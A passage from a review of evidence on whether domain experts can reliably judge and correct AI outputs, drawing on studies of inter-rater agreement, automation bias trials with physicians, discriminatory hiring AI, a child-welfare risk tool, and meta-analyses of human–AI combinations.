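The results are more encouraging for clearly good answers. Physicians split on only 1.9 per cent of cases where nearly all the verdicts on an answer were favourable, compared with 38.5 per cent where fewer than half were. Part of this difference is automatic, because the analysis used the same verdicts to measure both quality and disagreement. In a version that avoided most of this overlap, physicians still disagreed more about borderline answers, but the effect was smaller.

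*ClinConsensus* (2026), which evaluates Chinese medical models, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 matching decisions and found "substantial but non-uniform" agreement. Many of the answers that were hardest to judge were plausible overall but left important advice implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which medicines to avoid. A physician may mentally fill in the missing advice without noticing that a patient could not.

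### Professional work in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI evaluation, covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from an AI system and a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average, far more time than most overseers will have for a single output.

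Pairs of graders agreed about 71 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a matching verdict as full agreement, opposite preferences as none, and a preference paired with a tie as half. Two graders who each tossed a coin would score 50 per cent on this measure. Correcting for that level of chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.4, or lower if one side usually won. They did not report kappa, which they considered less directly applicable to scores with three ordered levels, but they could have used a weighted version, which can handle ordered scores.

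Professionals agreed most about the work of the weaker models, which was easier to distinguish from a human's. The strongest models tested were from 2025, so professionals may agree less about the work of current models.

Experts can prefer one piece of work to another without being able to find its errors. The graders often considered style and format as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A financial analyst might prefer the better-presented of two reports but miss a wrong figure in it. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, since Grok's outputs, for example, occasionally included its name.

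### Mental health and law

Among these studies, experts agreed least when judging mental health responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists had shared instructions and a calibrated rubric with eight factors. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than disagreement among the raters. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum acceptable.

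The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD. Some gave consistently harsher ratings than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If a company had hired one of them to decide whether its chatbot was safe for suicidal users, the answer would have depended heavily on which one it hired.

Clinicians sometimes agree more than this about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians used a rubric called VERA-MH to judge how chatbots detected and responded to suicide risk, and they agreed most of the time. They judged one kind of risk, using labels such as "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", while the psychiatrists rated many kinds of response on general scales. The narrower task may explain the better agreement, but this is only a guess because the two studies also used different clinicians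 and responses.

Results from law also vary. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers marked legal reasoning one issue at a time and agreed strongly. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German law, reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 23.9 raw points apart on average. The panel's average mark was still quite reliable, with an ICC of 0.84, because individual differences partly cancel out. If a panel has three members, an ICC of 0.84 for their average implies only about 0.64 for one reviewer alone, and the lower figure is the relevant one for a small lender with a single overseer.

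In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave three trained examiners the same 15 answers to questions from the Thai bar exam, along with the official marking rules and a model answer. The examiners' agreement was only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. But they and 26 AI judges all gave similar marks to the ten answers for which the rules fully prescribed the marking. The examiners disagreed about the other five, where they read the same rules differently. Fifteen answers are too few to show how common such cases are.

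Three of the AI judges reached an alpha of 0.77 on the same answers, mostly because they chose the reading that most examiners favoured. They agreed with each other more than the examiners did, but this does not make the majority reading correct. If a developer chose an AI judge because it agreed with most examiners, the minority reading would disappear from the results even though no one had decided it was wrong.

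The weak conclusion, that domain experts are necessary, assumes that nobody else can recognise the same errors, so the performance of AI judges is relevant to it. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with the professionals 66 per cent of the time, only about five percentage points less than the professionals agreed with one another. The best AI judges in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* also came close to the agreement of individual physicians.

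However, similar average agreement can hide important differences. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether answers expressed enough uncertainty. With VERA-MH, the AI judge tended to be stricter than clinicians, most often by labelling a response harmful when they thought it was best practice. These differences could be detected only because clinicians had judged the same outputs. This suggests experts are still needed to set and check the standard, though perhaps not to review every output.

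### Ratings of research ideas compared with results

Few evaluations check an expert's verdict against a later outcome. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford did so for research ideas in natural-language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. The experts in their studies had machine-learning expertise as part of their field, but the studies are still a useful test of whether experts can recognize good AI outputs on topics they know well.

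In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers each wrote a proposal, and an AI system wrote proposals on the same topics. Then 79 researchers, including some who had written proposals, reviewed them without knowing where they came from, spending about half an hour on each review. On a ten-point scale for novelty, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84.

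The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and tested whether one group's ratings matched the other's choice of the best and worst quarter of ideas. They matched 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0 per cent in an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 71.9 per cent for submissions about language models to ICLR, another AI conference. Reviewers at those conferences read completed papers, which probably made their task easier.

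For the second study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned to them at random, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then judged the papers and code, again without knowing who or what had produced the idea. The average scores, out of ten, were:

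| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects this difference could easily be chance. Their scores fell more than those of the human ideas, and the difference in decline was statistically significant on all four measures. This is worrying for oversight because the reviewers were roughly right about how effective the human ideas would be on average, but much too optimistic about the AI ones.

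The early ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. Si and colleagues correlated scores from before and after the work, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones. For excitement among AI ideas, it was −0.32, so the proposals that reviewers first found most exciting tended, if anything, to get lower excitement scores later.

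This is partly because the first reviewers often assumed the experiments would succeed. The second group could see the results and noticed problems such as weak comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. The researchers who carried out the ideas also changed some of them. In six AI projects, they replaced a costly evaluation by human participants with an automatic one, which removed a feature that had appealed to at least one of the first reviewers. Excluding those six projects did not change the main result.

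These correlations probably understate what the experts knew. The samples were small and the reviewers' scores were noisy, which weakens any correlation. The later scores were also opinions, although the reviewers based them on experimental results. Predicting whether a research project will succeed is also harder than noticing that a drug dose is ten times too high. It is more like approving a loan or a treatment plan, where the quality of the decision depends on what happens later.

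### When expert intuition is trustworthy

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) helps explain why experts do well at some of these tasks and badly at others. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, and Kahneman had studied professionals whose confident judgements were often wrong. Although the two psychologists came from opposing traditions, they agreed that accurate intuition requires both a regular environment, where the available cues predict what happens, and long practice with good feedback.

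Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they watch for infections, because infections produce recurring signs and blood tests soon show whether the nurse was right. In one study, some nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before the infant's blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed their cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. If an AI system reported that an infant was well and an experienced nurse disagreed, the hospital should take her doubts seriously even if she could not justify them.

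Psychiatrists who assess suicide risk are in a much worse position. Suicide is rare and depends partly on what happens after the consultation. If a patient survives, the psychiatrist may never know whether the risk was low or the treatment worked. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. A psychiatrist who rates a chatbot's reply has even less to learn from, because she does not find out what the user did next. The poor agreement about suicide and self-harm is consistent with this, but it could also arise because psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk.

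The conditions apply to individual tasks rather than whole professions. A psychiatrist can see within minutes whether a question has made a patient stop talking, so her intuition about which questions do this may be excellent. A nurse who is good at spotting infections may have had no feedback on discharge plans written by an AI system. Hospitals therefore need to consider what an expert has practised, as well as her job title and years of experience.

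An expert's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate, which he called the illusion of validity. Reputation is also a limited guide, because it depends on colleagues who may have no better feedback than the expert does. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking those colleagues. A safer way to choose an overseer is to give candidates a set of outputs with known faults and count how many they find.

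Some judgements hardly depend on intuition. A lawyer who doubts an AI system's answer can read the cited case to check whether the answer describes the court's opinion accurately. This may be one reason for the high kappa in *Hallucination-Free?*, where reviewers judged whether answers were correct and properly supported by legal sources.

### Legitimate disagreement and error

Defenders of expert oversight can reply that low agreement does not always mean poor judgement, because competent professionals may hold different but reasonable views. The best evidence for this comes from Jafari and colleagues, who interviewed their three psychiatrists and found three coherent approaches. One psychiatrist put safety first, one emphasised keeping the user engaged, and one emphasised culture. A reply that immediately directs a distressed user to a crisis line might satisfy the first psychiatrist and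 seem cold to the second. Averaging their scores would give a middling score that reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

The interviews are not conclusive, though. Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision. A psychiatrist might give inconsistent ratings and then sincerely describe a principle that fits most of them. Three participants are also too few to show how common each approach is in the profession.

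One way to separate a real difference of opinion from noise is to show the same expert the same output again some weeks later. If she reverses her verdict without new information, her professional philosophy cannot explain the change. The HealthBench data do not allow this test because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and, for borderline cases with abnormal cells, repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

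An older experiment described by Kahneman and Klein shows how much this inconsistency can reduce accuracy. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models contained no information that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage must have come from applying the same weights every time.

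An assessor could also test whether a particular dispute is about missing facts by adding the patient's age, medicines and history, then asking both physicians to judge again. Physicians in the HealthBench data disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, and on 13.2 per cent of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4 per cent. That figure should have been much higher if legitimate differences over unsettled medicine were the main cause of disagreement. However, missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

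Experts should also separate what they expect to happen from what they think matters most. Suppose one of two psychiatrists objects to opening with a crisis line because she believes users will leave the conversation. A company could test that prediction. If both psychiatrists accepted the result and still disagreed about how much risk to take to keep the user talking, they would be disagreeing about values. Consistent ratings alone would not show that a disagreement is about values, since an expert can apply a mistaken belief consistently for years.

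Evaluations can then treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems judge the urgency of medical problems, uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. It can then measure accuracy on the clear cases and compare the system's uncertainty with the physicians' on the ambiguous ones. This avoids marking a system wrong for agreeing with a reasonable minority, but a case where all the physicians make the same mistake will count as clear.

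Even legitimate disagreement among experts is a problem for the strong conclusion that a domain expert with a structured assessment is sufficient. If two competent psychiatrists would give opposite verdicts on a chatbot, the company can get the verdict it wants by choosing the psychiatrist. *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) would give domain experts the final say on whether an AI system's answers are correct in their field, and technical staff could not overrule them. When Gren and Dobslaw used the framework in companies, they found that senior experts often interpreted company policy differently. The experts had to settle these conflicts in a shared set of documents on which the AI system would base its answers.

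Gren and Dobslaw do not report how often the experts disagreed or whether they agreed more afterwards. Their solution makes sense for a question such as how parental leave affects holiday entitlement, because a company can decide what its policy means. A panel of psychiatrists can likewise decide which risks a chatbot should avoid. But whether a particular reply makes suicide more likely is a question of fact, which the panel cannot settle by agreeing.

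## Whether experts correct AI advice in practice

A radiologist who would notice a small bleed when reading a scan alone may miss it if a program has already marked the scan as clear. The correction premise holds that experts will act on their own judgement at work, where the AI's answer often comes first and other cases are waiting. Most studies record only the expert's final decision, so they cannot show whether an expert who left an error uncorrected overlooked it or noticed it and let it stand.

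### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's advice. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the radiologist overlooks a bleed on a scan the program passed. In an error of commission, the overseer acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the radiologist orders treatment for a healthy patient because of a false alarm.

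Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, a general tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies of it have found the effect, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This is a problem for the argument that experts make good overseers, since a physician confident enough to contradict a wrong recommendation can also reject a correct one.

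Whether experts trust AI too much or too little may depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while most studies of algorithm aversion involve predictions of human behavior. If the pattern holds, a radiologist is more likely to trust a program too much, and a loan officer too little. But the pattern may also reflect which tasks researchers chose to study.

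### When review prevents more errors than it causes

An overseer who never overrides anything is useless, and one who overrides too much can be worse than useless. A short calculation shows where the line falls. Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The overseer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and she wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct outputs, turning each of them into an error. The error rate after her review is:

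e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The first part is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she creates. Review helps if the total is lower than *e*, the error rate without her. This simplifies to:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

If a system is wrong 3 per cent of the time, an overseer who catches 70 per cent of its errors will correct 21 of the 30 errors in 1,000 outputs. If she also overrides 21 of the 970 correct outputs, or about 2.2 per cent, the total stays at 30 errors. Above that rate, the organisation would make fewer errors without her.

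The limit becomes stricter as the system becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil:

| AI error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs, at a 70% catch rate | Wrongful-override rate at which review stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 17.5% |
| 10% | 70 | 7.8% |
| 3% | 21 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 7 | 0.7% |

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often untrue. If the program's errors are missed bleeds, the radiologist's wrongful overrides are false alarms, and a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, then she can wrongly override up to about 22 per cent of correct outputs before her review does more harm than good. In hiring or lending, the two kinds of error may be equally harmful, since an unfair rejection is as bad for the applicant whether it comes from a manager or a machine. The formula also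 leaves out the time the overseer spends, and it assumes that when she overrides a wrong answer, her replacement is correct.

The catch rate and the wrongful-override rate tend to rise and fall together. If a radiologist becomes more suspicious of the program, she will probably catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct findings. Her review becomes more useful only if she gets better at telling errors from correct findings, or if she started out far too trusting. A study that counts only how many planted errors reviewers catch therefore omits how often they reject correct advice, which is also needed to judge their review.

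### Physicians who received wrong advice

The most direct test of whether AI training protects experts from automation bias is a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. A group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

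Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, and could also use conventional reference sources. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

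Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to marked the answers. The most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative 9, while most other items, such as a finding that supported the diagnosis, earned 1 point each. The results, as percentages of the available marks, were:

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
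|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9 | 73.3 | 11.6 | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5 | 76.1 | 14.4 | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

The usually quoted 14-point drop is the adjusted figure from a statistical model. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 11.6 points.

Both figures are averages over all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group offered flawed advice averaged about 62 per cent on the other three, some 23 points below the comparison group. The effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

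Automation bias probably explains only part of this gap, because the comparison group had correct answers available. A physician who ignored ChatGPT and relied on her own knowledge would probably score lower than one who copied a correct answer. The trial would have needed a third group with no AI to separate the harm of bad advice from the absence of good advice.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another experiment, in which a team led by Jabbour showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI model. The clinicians' accuracy fell from its baseline to 61.7 per cent. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. So bad advice can make clinicians less accurate, and explanations do not necessarily help them notice that it is bad.

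The Pakistani trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every physician took it. Physicians without it might have done worse. Still, a medical degree and a course on language models were not enough to prevent a large drop in performance, even though physicians could choose whether to use the AI and had more than 12 minutes per case.

Experience in the field helps, but only up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Their accuracy was:

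| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would see no reason to prefer the experienced ones as overseers. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but less than half the time. The researchers invented the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

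Figures from routine care are less alarming, though they come from a narrower task. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and about 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Physicians can check such a reading against the trace itself, which may be why clinicians caught a much larger share of errors than in the mammogram study.

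### Whether warnings help

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They recruited 72 physicians with AI training and gave them six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone received deliberate errors in three of the six. Half the physicians also saw two cues beside each recommendation they opened. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown so that they would not expect perfection. The second was an accuracy rating and a traffic light for the case at hand, based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

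According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Clinical Trials Finder, the light was red if the three models' average confidence was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but less than 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent. The physician saw a standard caution even when the light was green.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points). The benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. This trial and the one that found a 14-point drop used different versions of ChatGPT and compared different things, so we can't conclude that the cues reversed half of that drop. We also don't know which cue helped, because the physicians received both together.

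The result gives some support to the strong conclusion that domain experts can oversee AI if specialists put what they know into a well-designed procedure. These physicians did not need to understand how ChatGPT works to use a red light. But somebody had to choose the three models, set the thresholds and check that the light turned red in the right cases, which requires at least expertise in measurement.

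The method may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice themselves, so there was no reason to expect other models to make the same mistake. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own, other models may make the same one, since developers train them on much of the same text. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which might be worse than seeing no light.

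Half the cases in the trial contained errors. By the break-even formula, a warning that helps at that error rate can do harm in a clinic where errors are rarer. For example, a warning might raise the catch rate by 10 percentage points and the wrongful-override rate by 2. If half the outputs are wrong, 1,000 outputs will contain 50 more corrected errors and 10 new ones. If 3 per cent are wrong, they will contain 3 more corrected errors and about 19 new ones. The traffic lights may or may not have this effect, but a trial with so many errors could not rule it out.

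### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The largest experiment with professionals outside medicine comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to test whether they would correct an AI system that discriminates.

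The researchers first paid 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and also received a loan and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models on the results to predict how well each applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both.

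Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Some had no AI, some had the fair system and some had the generic one. Those with AI could see how it graded each applicant and how heavily it weighted each characteristic. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so nobody needed technical knowledge to discover the problem. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

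EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, but leaves out how little they followed either. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, which is nearly the opposite of what a reader of the summary might suppose.

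Yet the discriminatory advice affected the outcome. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. A person can evidently distrust a system, reject much of its advice and still be influenced by its bias, if the advice is biased in the same direction every time. Low reliance on a system therefore does not guarantee that an overseer is correcting its errors.

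Gaudeul and colleagues also say that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, but their statistical results are a little weaker than this claim suggests. Professionals' stated preferences for one gender or nationality influenced their choices, but no more with an AI system than without one. The fair system reduced overall gender bias but not nationality bias, and it did not reduce the influence of individual preferences.

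Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest some reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. In terms of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, these professionals had the power to override the AI and had been told about the fault. They seem to have lacked the intention to correct it, or an instruction to do so, neither of which training in machine learning would have provided.

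The experiment was artificial because the job was adding numbers for five minutes and each application had only six characteristics. The payments also gave people a reason to follow the discriminatory system, which was the more accurate of the two. But real employers can create the same conflict when they reward managers for results and address fairness only in a policy document.

### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

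The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began using a tool that scored calls from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children would come to harm. Call workers used the score, the call itself and the family's records to decide whether to investigate. If the tool predicted a particularly high risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

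A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to use incorrect data and display the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. The fault provided a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to such errors, because planting them in real child-abuse cases would be unethical.

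The workers paid attention to the tool, investigating more of the high-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones after its introduction, but they did not follow it blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher than displayed and about 30 per cent of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have carried the mandatory label, however low the displayed score was. After the visits, among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the call workers had good reasons for their decisions.

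The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake, a real but modest difference. Deciding not to investigate a correctly labelled call was not necessarily a mistake, because the county did not expect workers to follow the score in every case, and some calls with a high score do not need an investigation.

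De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had time to look at the family's correct records, which they could still see even when the tool had used the wrong ones. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so new recruits might do less well. The tool showed a score without explanation, which may have encouraged workers to look at the case themselves. These reasons are all plausible, but a study of past decisions cannot establish which of them mattered.

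A wrong score in this study is one that differs from what the tool would have shown without the fault, whether or not it was accurate about the child. The workers could read many of the records that the tool was supposed to use, so it is not very surprising that they often agreed with the corrected score. An overseer whose only information is what the AI system shows her would not have this advantage. The errors were also mostly small, and the workers seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool itself was faulty.

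A recent medical trial also found no sign that experts copy AI output in their daily work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that assisted consultations with specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a physician's notes whether she had received the chatbot's help, and its accuracy was little better than chance. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. The analysis also did not look at what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

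### What happens on average

Results differ between studies, so it helps to combine them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, much as an overseer does.

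Hedges' g puts results from different tasks on a common scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The first result matters to a hospital that wants to help its radiologists. A hospital that already has the AI program and wants to know whether adding a radiologist will reduce errors should compare the combination with the AI alone.

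The answer depends heavily on who is better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
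|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 decisions both when identifying birds and when spotting fake hotel reviews. With people making the final decisions, errors fell to 10 for birds, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. For hotel reviews, errors rose to 31, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that reliable intuition requires feedback, since most people get plenty of feedback on what birds look like and almost none on which reviews are fake.

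These averages need some care because the results varied widely between experiments, and the participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors. Many of the AI systems were older, predictive ones. The researchers measured only performance, not accountability. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text, and its October 2026 release draws on 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents did nearly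 all the searching, reading and data extraction, and humans checked just 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain.

Clinical studies alone give much the same result. A 2025 review of 52 such studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone, or than whichever of the two performed better alone.

In the newer studies, unlike in the 2024 analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, and people and AI together did better when they handled separate parts of the task. These are correlations, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. But they suggest that a hospital might benefit more from having a radiologist read the kinds of scan that the program handles badly, such as those taken after surgery, than from having her check every finding it produces.

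### Time, workload and authority

Most of these experiments gave people more time and freedom than they would have at work. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on automated advice. If hurry cuts an overseer's catch rate from 70 to 20 per cent on a system with 3 per cent errors, the break-even formula shows that the share of correct outputs they can override without making results worse overall falls from 2.2 to 0.6 per cent.

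In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Some switched to looking for mistakes they thought the system was likely to make, or concentrated on borderline grades. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it depends on knowing where the system tends to fail.

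The health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of expert review with almost no time. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna computer system picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis on a list, and that company doctors then signed off the rejections in batches. According to the internal documents they cited, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that the system helped it pay doctors faster. The reviewers were qualified doctors with the authority to approve a claim, but 1.2 seconds was too little time to apply their medical training. The software apparently matched codes and did not use machine learning, but experts reviewing AI advice would face the same problem with so little time.

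Even experts who have time to correct AI advice can lack the authority to do so. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a call with a mandatory label, but not to follow the label. An extra step like this will discourage some good overrides as well as some bad ones. The workers still overrode a third of the labels, but they might not have done so under a manager who counted overrides as mistakes. Incentives can also make people less likely to defer to AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions.

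Holding overseers responsible is fair only if they can do the job. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where they cannot. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, when an automated system fails, its human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what it did, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

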